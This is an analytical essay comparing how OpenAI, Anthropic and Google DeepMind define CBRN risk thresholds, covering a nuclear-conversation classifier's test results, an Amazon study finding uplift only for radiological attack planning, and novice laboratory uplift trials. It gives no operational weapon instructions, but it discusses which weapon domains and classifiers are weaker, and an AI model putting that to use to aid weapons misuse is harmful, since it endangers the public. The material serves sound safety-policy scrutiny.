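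A radiological attack could probably meet OpenAI's minimum only through economic damage. The worst radiological attack in the database that Gupta and colleagues use caused 50 casualties, a count that includes the injured. None of the three companies has published an estimate of the economic damage, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster gives a rough idea of what contamination can cost. Three reactors melted down, more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and in 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost at about 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion at the time. A dirty bomb would normally spread far less material and would probably cost less, although contamination costs more per square kilometre in a dense city than in the countryside.

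The cost would also depend on the government's response, because a stricter clean-up standard keeps an area closed for longer. The same attack could therefore fall above or below OpenAI's minimum. Most of the cost would build up over years of cleaning, relocation and lost business, and a city can recover from contamination if it spends enough. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Radiological weapons probably belong below OpenAI's minimum and above the legal minimums. A lower tier, such as Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Level, suits them better than full tracking or open-ended research.

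Chemical weapons have a similar problem at the upper thresholds. In principle, they can meet OpenAI's general minimum, since an accidental gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. But terrorists have done much less harm with chemicals. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, most of them not gravely.

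Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical in this category in two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. That wording could cover a new chemical agent, but OpenAI's only example is biological, and part of the danger it describes is ease of transmission, which poisons lack. The second way mentions only biological threats, and requires a model connected to laboratory tools to complete the whole process of making one without human help.

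Anthropic names chemical weapons in the heading and definition of CB-2, but the comparison with COVID-19 also applies to them. Anthropic thinks a chemical attacker would probably need many separate attacks to cause a catastrophe on that scale. Removing chemical weapons from either company's upper threshold would therefore change very little.

Keeping all four kinds of weapon in one category makes some sense. If a company left chemical weapons out, its policy would not cover an unexpected discovery in chemistry until the company rewrote it. But including them may lead readers to think the company has tested for a chemical catastrophe when it has mostly argued that one is unlikely.

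### Nuclear tests with and without secrets

OpenAI used to test its releases for nuclear and radiological capability. When it evaluated its o1 model in 2024, its framework still had a single CBRN category. OpenAI gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a set of harder questions about expert knowledge, including what specialists learn by doing. It also ran what it called a structured expert probing campaign.

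Nine specialists took part in the campaign. OpenAI screened them for government and industry experience, trained them on its risk levels, and tested their understanding with a 20-question quiz. They then held free-form conversations with a version of o1 that had no safety training, to see whether it could help make a weapon. OpenAI classed 32 of the 42 conversations as Low risk and 10 as Medium. Four were initially rated High, but additional experts reviewed them and lowered the rating. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, Medium meant that the model gave people who were already experts meaningfully better help than a textbook or search engine would.

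OpenAI concluded that o1, with its safeguards on, couldn't meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon. It noted that it had used no classified information and couldn't assess some steps in developing such a weapon, and said that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy.

The exercise was a serious attempt, but it is weaker evidence about capability than it might seem. OpenAI's conclusion applies to the model with its refusals in place, and the four lowered ratings suggest that the result depended heavily on individual judgement. OpenAI also gave no separate figures for dirty bombs and nuclear weapons. The experts' assessment was probably sound if most of the Medium conversations were about dirty bombs, because secrecy hardly limits what a specialist can judge there. If most were about nuclear weapons, the experts may have missed something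 because they didn't have access to secret information.

Anthropic had already begun working with the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. From April 2024, the NNSA tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Government testers could compare the model's answers with classified facts, which OpenAI's nine experts could not do.

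After a year of these tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for Claude's traffic and announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

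Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA had secrets to protect and Anthropic had its users' data. They settled on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported three results:

- The classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons.
- It flagged none of the harmless ones.
- It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

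The classifier raised no false alarms, so all its mistakes were dangerous prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8% of all the test prompts and 5.2% of the dangerous ones, so about 73% of the test prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been dangerous. The share in real traffic is far smaller, and Anthropic calls nuclear conversations of any kind rare.

A set of 300 prompts with that mix has only about 80 harmless ones. Finding no false alarms among them is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter at scale. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, and one conversation in 100,000 was about building a nuclear weapon. In ten million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

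Anthropic encountered this problem when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Anthropic's announcement mentions no real attackers, as would be expected if they are very rare.

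The classifier is a safeguard, and its accuracy doesn't measure how much Claude could help with a weapon. The partnership is still relevant to OpenAI's argument about secrecy, because government staff tested a commercial model inside their own secure system and then told the company enough to act on. To meet its own criterion of measurability, OpenAI only has to be able to "construct or adopt" an evaluation, so a government test could be enough if officials were willing to share a result. Nuclear capability can therefore be measured despite the secrecy, though it is hard for a company to do alone.

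The work also fits Anthropic's reason for removing nuclear weapons from its thresholds six months later, which was about access to materials. It doesn't explain why Anthropic removed radiological weapons. Anthropic describes NNSA's list as a set of indicators for nuclear weapons development and doesn't mention dirty bombs.

### A study of all four weapons

Gupta and colleagues tested how one model affected attack planning for each of the four kinds of weapon. Most of the team work or used to work at Amazon, which makes the Nova models, and the rest are CBRN specialists at the firm Nemesys Insights. They describe the model only as a pre-release frontier model, but it was almost certainly one of Amazon's, because the developer changed the model's core training after the study.

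The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and report 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts, participants had taken at least one relevant college-level course but hadn't finished a degree in the field. The nuclear part had no minimum. Each participant played an attacker and wrote a plan. In three of the four parts, the attacker was a lone actor with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties.

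In the nuclear part, by contrast, participants planned how a smuggler with $75,000 could acquire fissile material and take it across a border, but not how to design or build a weapon. The result is therefore relevant to Anthropic's argument about access to materials, but barely relevant to OpenAI's argument about classified design.

For each weapon, the researchers divided participants into three groups:

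- The crossover group planned with an ordinary search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second.
- The control group planned with the search engine and then stopped.
- The treatment group planned with the model from the start.

This let the researchers measure two kinds of uplift against a baseline of ordinary internet search. *Generative uplift* is the improvement when people create a plan with the model, measured by comparing the treatment group with everyone who planned without it. *Revisionist uplift* is the improvement when people use the model to revise an existing plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's two versions. A model might be good at one and poor at the other, and in at least one domain Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions.

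Sixty-seven specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Each plan received four to six ratings, from technical experts and from specialists in terrorism or organised crime. For the uplift to count as material, at least one score had to rise by 10% or more of its range. The rise also had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many scores, and to appear in both the generative and the revisionist comparison.

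| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear (smuggling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Instruction that experts rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Estimated chance that a model-assisted plan would succeed in delivery | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Historical benchmark for delivery | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |

Only the radiological part showed material uplift, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for radiological weapons. Biology, which both companies put first, gave the least cause for concern. Gupta and colleagues concluded that developers must evaluate each domain independently.

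The study is also evidence against part of OpenAI's case for moving radiological weapons from tracking to research. Amazon defined a radiological scenario, found qualified people to judge the plans, and changed a model because of the result. If a developer can do that without classified information, radiological capability is measurable enough to track, and OpenAI would need another reason not to track it.

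Severity could be that reason, because the goal in the radiological scenario was to expose 100 people to dangerous radiation, far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition. A model that makes a small attack easier doesn't necessarily make a severe one possible, so the finding is a better argument for a lower tier than for a full threshold.

The uplift may be modest. Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as slightly above the threshold when they compare it with earlier studies, and in their discussion they emphasize the gains in plans that people wrote with the model from the start. The revisionist measure is also less reliable than the generative one because nobody revised a plan without the model, so the measure includes whatever people gained from another four hours and a second look. Those gains can't fully account for the radiological result,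 which also required a generative gain.

The historical benchmarks are another reason for caution. Gupta and colleagues used them in a separate test of whether plans were reliable enough to worry about. The benchmark for each weapon is the share of real plots that ended in an attack or, for nuclear smuggling, the share of thefts in which nobody recovered the material. Few radiological plots have succeeded, so radiological plans had to reach only 7%, while chemical plans had to reach 55%. If the benchmark had been 7% for all four weapons, the chemical and nuclear plans would have passed as well, and if it had been 55%, none would have. This test doesn't affect the finding of material uplift, but it makes the radiological plans look more exceptional than they were.

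The study found "no material uplift", but it could easily have missed a small improvement because each group had between 35 and 49 people and there were so many scores to correct for. When people revised the chemical plans with the model, the plans improved on some operational scores, although not by enough to meet the full test.

All these results rest on written plans that nobody carried out, so experts had to guess how likely each one was to work. Someone who understands a task well enough to plan it may still be unable to perform it, especially if it takes laboratory skill. Participants also wrote under time pressure, while a real attacker could take weeks or months. Because of that pressure, the experts were told not to mark participants down for brevity if they seemed able to supply the missing detail.

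When experts scored a step in a plan, they had to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded, so anyone scoring the production stage assumed that the attacker already had the materials. Most of the individual scores therefore don't reflect the difficulty of getting materials, which is Anthropic's reason for leaving out radiological weapons. The experts considered the whole chain of steps only in their overall ratings.

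Before wider release, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the weaknesses found in the study and updated its content filters. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon had shown that its safeguards could remove the measured uplift, as a release decision requires. The model may still have the underlying knowledge if the safeguards fail.

### Biological tests standing in for chemical ones

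OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability together but prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for both. Its stated reason is that biological threats could be more severe. That is a good reason to spend more effort on biology, but it doesn't show that a model's biology score predicts its chemical ability. Showing that would require evidence that the two rise together from model to model.

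Anthropic also tests mostly for biological risks. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) has a section on all four CBRN risks, but the threat models and tests in that section focus on biology.

By 2026 Anthropic had added some chemical testing. Two specialists in defence against chemical weapons probed Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside reader's summary of the system card, reports that they found, much as in biology, that the model multiplied what a capable person could do but produced no novel insights. Anthropic also maintained classifiers for the most important chemical weapons content. The system card has about one page on chemical risk and about nine on biological risk.

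Anthropic's later reports combine chemical and biological risks. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 "on chemical and biological risks" but not CB-2, and described the safeguards on the related Claude Fable 5.1 as biological. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it refers to chemical and biological protections. A reader can't tell from either statement whether the model would have reached CB-1 on chemistry alone.

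Similarly, one of Anthropic's goals for its safeguards was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, with a focus on classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October. Anthropic judged the new system by comparing it with bug bounties on its biological classifiers. A good jailbreak often works across subjects, so the comparison is indirect evidence about chemistry.

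There is little published evidence on whether a model's biological capability predicts its chemical capability, and the results are mixed. Anthropic's two specialists found similar strengths and limits in the two fields. Gupta and colleagues found a large gap, with expert-level ratings of 69% for chemical instruction and 19% for biological. However, different specialists judged each field, and the chemists may have been more generous. Both results also come from a single model at a single time. To test the indicator properly, a company would have to run matched biological and chemical tests on a series of models and check whether a jump in one score comes with a jump in the other. None of the three companies appears to have published such a comparison.

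Gupta and colleagues' chemical result also shows that a model can give good instruction without providing much uplift. Experts rated most of the model's chemical instruction highly, yet plans written with its help weren't materially better than those people wrote with a search engine. Presumably much of the same information was already easy to find. A company that infers chemical uplift from a biology quiz is therefore assuming both that results in biology carry over to chemistry and that a model which answers correctly gives people help they didn't already have.

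Using biological tests as an indicator of chemical risk is less of a problem for the most capable models. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in the joint category since July 2025, and Anthropic treats its own as having reached CB-1, so both frameworks already require safeguards against chemical misuse, whatever a chemical test would show. The indicator is riskier for smaller or specialised models. A model built for industrial chemistry might do badly at virology, stay below the threshold, and be released without the safeguards its chemical ability warrants. OpenAI could guard against this by running a short set of chemical tests on any model that scores below the threshold on the biological ones.

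## Who counts as a novice and who counts as an expert

A model can add to the danger from weapons by helping people make an existing weapon they couldn't have made before, or by helping skilled people make a new one that existing defences may not stop. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for the first case and another for the second. Google DeepMind made the same division in 2024, but its levels now depend on the attacker's resources and the amount of harm. The wording of a threshold determines how much a model must contribute before crossing it.

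### The definitions side by side

A dash in the table means that the threshold's wording leaves the point open.

| Threshold | Actor | Resources | Known or novel threat | Kind of help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Medium (2023) | Experts in advanced CBRN-related fields | – | Known | Meaningfully better assistance | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines |
| OpenAI High (2023) | An expert, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field | – | Novel for the expert, either for the beginner | Enabling the expert, or meaningfully better assistance for the beginner | Existing resources (implied) |
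| OpenAI Critical (2023) | An expert, anyone at all, or no human | – | Highly dangerous and novel for the expert, known for anyone else, regulated or novel with no human | Enabling the expert, meaningfully better assistance for anyone else, or completing the whole process | Existing resources (implied) |
| OpenAI High (2025) | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | – | Known | Meaningful assistance that enables the novice | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
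| OpenAI Critical (2025) | An expert, or no human | – | Highly dangerous and novel for the expert, regulated or novel (biological only) with no human | Enabling the expert, or completing the whole process | – |
| Anthropic CBRN-3 (2025) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree | Funding and up to a year | Either | Significant help | Online resources of 2023 |
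| Anthropic CBRN-4 (2025) | State programmes with expert teams | Moderate | Either | Substantial uplift, for example by speeding up existing work | – |
| Anthropic CB-1 (2026) | Same as CBRN-3 | – | Known | Significant help | – |
| Anthropic CB-2 (to May 2026) | Teams with expert backing | Moderate | Novel | Assistance | Unclear |
| Anthropic CB-2 (since May 2026) | A team supported by people with recent PhDs | Millions of dollars | Novel | Replacing a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 |
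| Google DeepMind amateur level (2024) | A non-expert | – | Known | Significantly enabling | Other means of causing harm |
| Google DeepMind expert level (2024) | Someone with a PhD or above | – | Novel | Significantly enabling | – |
| Google DeepMind CCL and TCL (2026) | – | Low to medium | Either | Uplift in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |

A model has to supply more knowledge to an attacker who starts with less, so a threshold for helping complete beginners is harder to reach than one for helping people with some training. In 2023 OpenAI used this difference to separate its High and Critical thresholds, but version 2 of its framework dropped the complete beginner and kept the novice with some training.

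OpenAI now describes a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as its example. Anthropic's example implies more years of study, but not necessarily in a useful subject. A civil engineer would fit it but might know too little biology or chemistry to meet OpenAI's description.

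OpenAI's threshold also requires only that the novice can create the threat, while Anthropic's requires that the novice can make or obtain the weapon and also deploy it. Anthropic's threshold is therefore harder to reach if deployment is the difficult step, and easier if someone could buy or steal a weapon they couldn't make.

The term "expert" is defined even more loosely. Google DeepMind set the minimum at a PhD in 2024, and OpenAI's current thresholds don't say what makes someone an expert. Anthropic's CB-2 describes a team that already has support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes but lacks one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there are hundreds. Google DeepMind's 2024 definition would have counted both the recent PhDs and the leading specialists as experts. A claim that a model "helps experts" could therefore mean that it brings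 recent PhDs up to the level of the best people in the field, or that it helps the best people do more than they already can.

### Known and novel threats

With a known weapon, the main worry is that more people could make it, though governments know what they are defending against. One capable team might be enough to make a novel weapon, and OpenAI pointed out in 2023 that defences such as vaccines would be much weaker against it or wouldn't exist. Two types of actor and two types of threat give four cases.

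| | Known threat | Novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | OpenAI High, Anthropic CB-1 | No threshold names this case |
| Expert | No current threshold names this case | OpenAI Critical, Anthropic CB-2 |

Google DeepMind's levels don't appear here because they could apply in any of the four cases, provided the attacker has low to medium resources and the harm is large enough.

No threshold covers novices developing novel weapons, but this gap hardly matters. A model that could help a novice develop one could presumably help an expert do the same, so it would reach the upper thresholds anyway.

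A more serious omission is help for experts working on known weapons, which both companies used to cover. OpenAI's Medium level was specifically about this case, though the company could still release a model that reached it. Anthropic's CBRN-4 included "substantially accelerating existing processes", which could apply to known weapons. The lowest tier in OpenAI's legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes minor uplift to experts, but no tier mentions major uplift to experts working on a known weapon. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers some known biological threats, but only if a model can complete the whole process without a human.

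OpenAI said in 2023 that it worried less about experts because they "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". In other words, they need less help and have more to lose. Both points are reasonable for a scientist with an ordinary career, but the point about having more to lose is weaker for a committed extremist with a doctorate and doesn't apply to someone whose government employs them to build weapons.

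None of the thresholds defines "novel", so it is unclear whether modified versions of known agents count. When Google DeepMind justified its expert level in 2024, it mentioned enhancements to existing agents as well as the discovery of new ones. OpenAI describes Critical capabilities in general as creating a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", but an enhanced agent has a precedent. A company that read "novel" narrowly could treat a substantially more dangerous version of an old weapon as a known threat, and an expert's work on it would then reach neither of OpenAI's thresholds.

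### From skill to resources

Google DeepMind dropped its amateur and expert levels in 2025 and now defines attackers by resources instead of skill. These often go together, but the change matters for attackers who have only one of them. One example is a researcher with a doctorate who acts alone and has little money. In 2024, a model that helped this person with a known threat reached neither level, because the amateur level excluded experts and the expert level required a novel threat. Under version 3.1, it reaches the CCL if the expected harm is severe. An extremist group without any scientists counted as non-experts in 2024, but now falls outside the definition if it has enough money.

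Resources are in some ways a better measure than skill, because money buys equipment, materials and time, and can also buy skill. Defining a threshold only by skill means assuming that knowledge is what the attacker lacks.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which attackers count as low- or medium-resourced. The glossary it added in version 3.1 covers models, thresholds and deployments, but has no entry for either term. The lone attackers in the study by Gupta and colleagues had $7,500, which most people would call low. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars as well-resourced, but Google DeepMind might consider the same team medium-resourced, since a national weapons programme can spend far more. A company can check whether someone has a degree, but it needs a figure to decide whether an attacker is medium-resourced. If Google DeepMind has one, it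 is presumably in the unpublished reference scenarios.

### From state programmes to teams

Anthropic changed the actor in its upper threshold twice in 14 months. When it added CBRN-4 in March 2025, the actor was a moderately resourced state programme. By February 2026 it was a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and since May 2026 it has been a well-resourced team. The change from "moderately" to "well" may not be a large increase in means, because a moderately resourced state programme could easily have a bigger budget than a private group with millions of dollars.

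Anthropic says in a footnote that it means "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". A small state programme could qualify, since the footnote's example is a "program" with millions of dollars. A large one probably couldn't, because it would already employ leading specialists, so the model wouldn't be replacing anyone.

The new focus has a practical advantage because refusals and classifiers can stop a team that has to use Claude as a customer, whereas a determined state might steal the weights. But it also means that no chemical or biological threshold now covers a model that makes an established state programme much faster.

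### From helping experts to replacing them

CBRN-4 was based on how much better a state programme would do with the model, while CB-2 is based on whether a team could now work without a specialist it would otherwise have had to recruit. Anthropic reasons that the shortage of such specialists is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A group with money and trained staff would have to approach one of a few hundred people, most of whom would refuse and some of whom might call the police. A model that can do the specialist's work removes that barrier.

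A model can help a team a great deal without replacing a specialist. For example, it might halve the time the team needs, but only because the team already has a leading specialist who knows what to ask. Another model might give somewhat worse advice than that specialist would, but still good enough for a team that has none. This second model would meet the new definition even if the best people in the field found it useless.

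Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers everything from designing a weapon to using it, but the model doesn't have to do all of that itself. The team must be able to complete the work with the model, and team members can supply the ordinary laboratory skill. OpenAI's Critical threshold has two parts. The first requires only that the model enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, so a model might reach it at about the same time as CB-2. The second requires the model and its equipment to complete the process without any human intervention, so a model could reach CB-2 long before it reached this part.

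### Whether the May 2026 change moved the bar

Anthropic has given two short explanations for rewording CB-2. In its version history, it says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what it had always intended. It believes that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model doesn't cross the new one.

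If that second claim is right, Anthropic has no reason to reopen its earlier findings that models were below the threshold. But the claim would also be true if the new threshold were much harder to reach, since a model that falls short of a low threshold also falls short of a higher one. To show that the new threshold is no harder to reach, Anthropic would have to argue that any model that met the old definition would also meet the new one.

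The strongest reason to think the bar rose is the change in the kind of help a model must provide. ConductAtlas summarises the earlier threshold as one about assisting teams, and a model can assist a team in many ways without replacing a world-leading specialist. The team must also be able to finish the whole job, so a model that solved one hard step would no longer meet the threshold if the other steps remained out of reach.

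The change of actor may offset the stricter test to some degree, because a better-resourced team can do more by itself and needs less help from the model to succeed. How much it does so depends on what Anthropic previously meant by "moderately resourced". If Anthropic always meant a team with a few million dollars and some recent graduates, the actor has not changed.

Judging by the wording alone, the threshold probably became harder to meet for models that speed up experts' work and stayed about the same for models that substitute for experts a team lacks. Anthropic may already have been applying the stricter test before it published the new text. Outsiders can't check this without seeing how Anthropic assessed a borderline model before May. The difference could matter soon, because CB-2 is the next threshold for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

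ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic alone decided the change was a clarification, and that outside reviewers or regulators might disagree. The commentary appears to be automatically generated, so it carries little weight as expert opinion, but the point is sound. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Nobody outside the company's governance has to agree that a new definition means the same as the old one. Anthropic could largely settle whether the change was a clarification by saying whether a model that greatly accelerated an expert team, without replacing anyone, would have crossed the threshold in April.

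### What the attacker could do without the model

The companies' baselines treat earlier AI models differently. In CB-2, Anthropic assumes the team already has the best models of 2023, so any help those models could provide doesn't count towards the threshold. Google DeepMind's baseline has no generative AI, so that help would count towards its threshold.

Fixing the baseline in the past prevents a slow increase in risk from going unnoticed. Suppose five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by half a percentage point. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor will find a trivial difference every time and could miss the total increase of 2.5 points over the fixed baseline.

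A baseline with a fixed date, such as OpenAI's 2021, becomes outdated as scientists publish new work. A model may tell a novice something that nobody knew in 2021 but that anyone can now look up. Under OpenAI's wording, that might count as uplift even though the model adds little to what the novice could find without it. Google DeepMind's baseline avoids this problem because it excludes generative AI without specifying a year, so it rises with ordinary scientific progress. But a world with the science of 2026 and no generative AI doesn't exist, so testers would have to approximate it by taking AI tools away from people who are used to having them.

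OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess a model's capability without comparing it to rivals' current models, which they consider later, when they decide which safeguards a release needs. That makes sense, because otherwise a model's capability would seem to fall whenever a competitor released something similar.

### A worked example

Two hypothetical cases show how much the definitions of "novice" and "expert" matter. In the first, 100 novices with small budgets each attempt an attack with a known weapon. In the second, five expert teams, each with a few million dollars, try to develop and use a novel weapon. In each case, the lower success rate is the baseline without the model, and the higher one is the rate with it.

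| | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 5 |
| Success rate | 1%, rising to 3% | 10%, rising to 14% |
| Expected successes | 1, rising to 3 | 0.5, rising to 0.7 |
| Deaths per success | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 50, rising to 150 | 500,000, rising to 700,000 |
| Added expected deaths | 100 | 200,000 |

The model triples the novices' success rate and raises the experts' by a factor of only 1.4, yet it adds 2,000 times as many expected deaths from the experts' attempts as from the novices'. The figure of 200,000 is an average over very different outcomes. A million people die if even one team succeeds, but there is still a 47% chance with the model that all five teams fail and nobody dies, compared with 59% without it.

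| Threshold | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Undecided | No, because they aren't novices |
| OpenAI Critical | No | Undecided |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Probably not, because 50 deaths per attack is hardly catastrophic | No, because they have more than basic backgrounds |
| Anthropic CB-2 | No | Undecided |
| Google DeepMind CCL | Probably not, if "severe" means thousands of deaths | Yes, if the teams count as medium-resourced |
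| Google DeepMind TCL | Probably | Yes, on the same condition |

Whether the model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for the novices depends on what it means to "enable" someone. The model has tripled their chances, but 97 out of 100 still fail. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for not making clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI could also decide that attacks of this size are too small to matter, since each kills far fewer people than its general minimum for severe harm. The definition of High doesn't include that minimum, though, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would count the deaths from separate attacks together.

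The verb "enable" is also ambiguous at the Critical threshold. The expert teams could already succeed one time in ten, so it is debatable whether a model that adds four percentage points has enabled them to do anything. A company that looked at expected deaths would almost certainly act, but one that looked for a new ability might reasonably conclude that the threshold hadn't been reached.

The model has probably reached CB-2 if the success rate rose because teams that had failed to recruit a specialist used the model instead. It hasn't if every team had a specialist and the model only saved them time, although the expected deaths are the same. Anthropic's older CBRN-4 threshold could have covered the time saved, but only if the teams belonged to state programmes.

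The baseline could change the result too. Suppose the teams would have succeeded 10% of the time with no AI, 13% with the best models of 2023, and 14% with the new one. Google DeepMind would still count an increase of four percentage points and 200,000 added deaths, because it compares the new model with no AI, while Anthropic would count one point and 50,000 added deaths, because it compares the new model with those of 2023.

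If the expert teams used a known weapon that was just as deadly, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have a threshold that clearly applied, despite the 200,000 expected deaths. A model this useful to experts would probably also help novices enough to reach High or CB-1, and the companies' leading models already have the safeguards for those levels. But neither company would have to consider the stronger protections associated with Critical or CB-2.

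The same forum post gives a reason to worry less about both cases. Small-scale misuse will probably happen before large-scale misuse, and a company that notices the small-scale misuse can withdraw a model it offers only through its own service. This argument is plausible for the novices, because their three expected successes would attract attention. It is less reassuring for the expert teams, because they might work in secret for years and the first visible sign could be an attack that kills a million people.

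The expert teams would add the same 100 expected deaths as the novices if their success rate rose from 10% to just 10.002%. No study could measure such a small change, so a company that wants to rule out that much added risk from experts has to rely on judgement about what the model knows and what the teams still lack.

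## What tests of novice and expert uplift have found

In the largest published laboratory trial with novices, those with access to AI models finished the work no more often than those with only the internet. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had already strengthened their safeguards in case their models could help novices make weapons. The evidence on experts comes mostly from question sets and from tests run by specialists, so interpreting it takes more judgement. Almost all the published results are about biology.

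### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy.

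The study randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no classifiers to block dangerous material. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group. The participants worked alone, received no written procedures, and had to pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

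The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, or 0.79 as a ratio. Because there were only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

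Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate they actually saw, they estimated about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, such as a true rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

The partial results slightly favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That gap was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

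After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32. The best guess is a modest benefit, and Hong and colleagues think the data probably rule out an average gain of more than 2.6 times per task.

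One explanation for the weak effect is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

In the DNA assembly task, the models also often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and the AI group submitted its first orders sooner but got them right no more often. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of the participants' conversations. The reanalysis found that incorrect advice was frequent, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current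 models. Still, better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Novices may also fail to get the right answer from a model that can give it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22% on a set of difficult virology questions, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may have used somewhat older models, but the gap is large. A person who can't recognise a wrong answer, or doesn't know what to ask next, gets much less from a model than you would expect from its test score.

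Participants had some advantages over an attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials from outside, and never had to join the separate tasks into one process. But they had only 156 hours, whereas Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-3 assumed up to a year, and they couldn't ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

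### Written plans and precautionary safeguards

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models improved people's plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan. One group had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without its usual protections. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer errors that expert assessors considered important. Anthropic's system card reports average scores of 25% for the internet group, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4.

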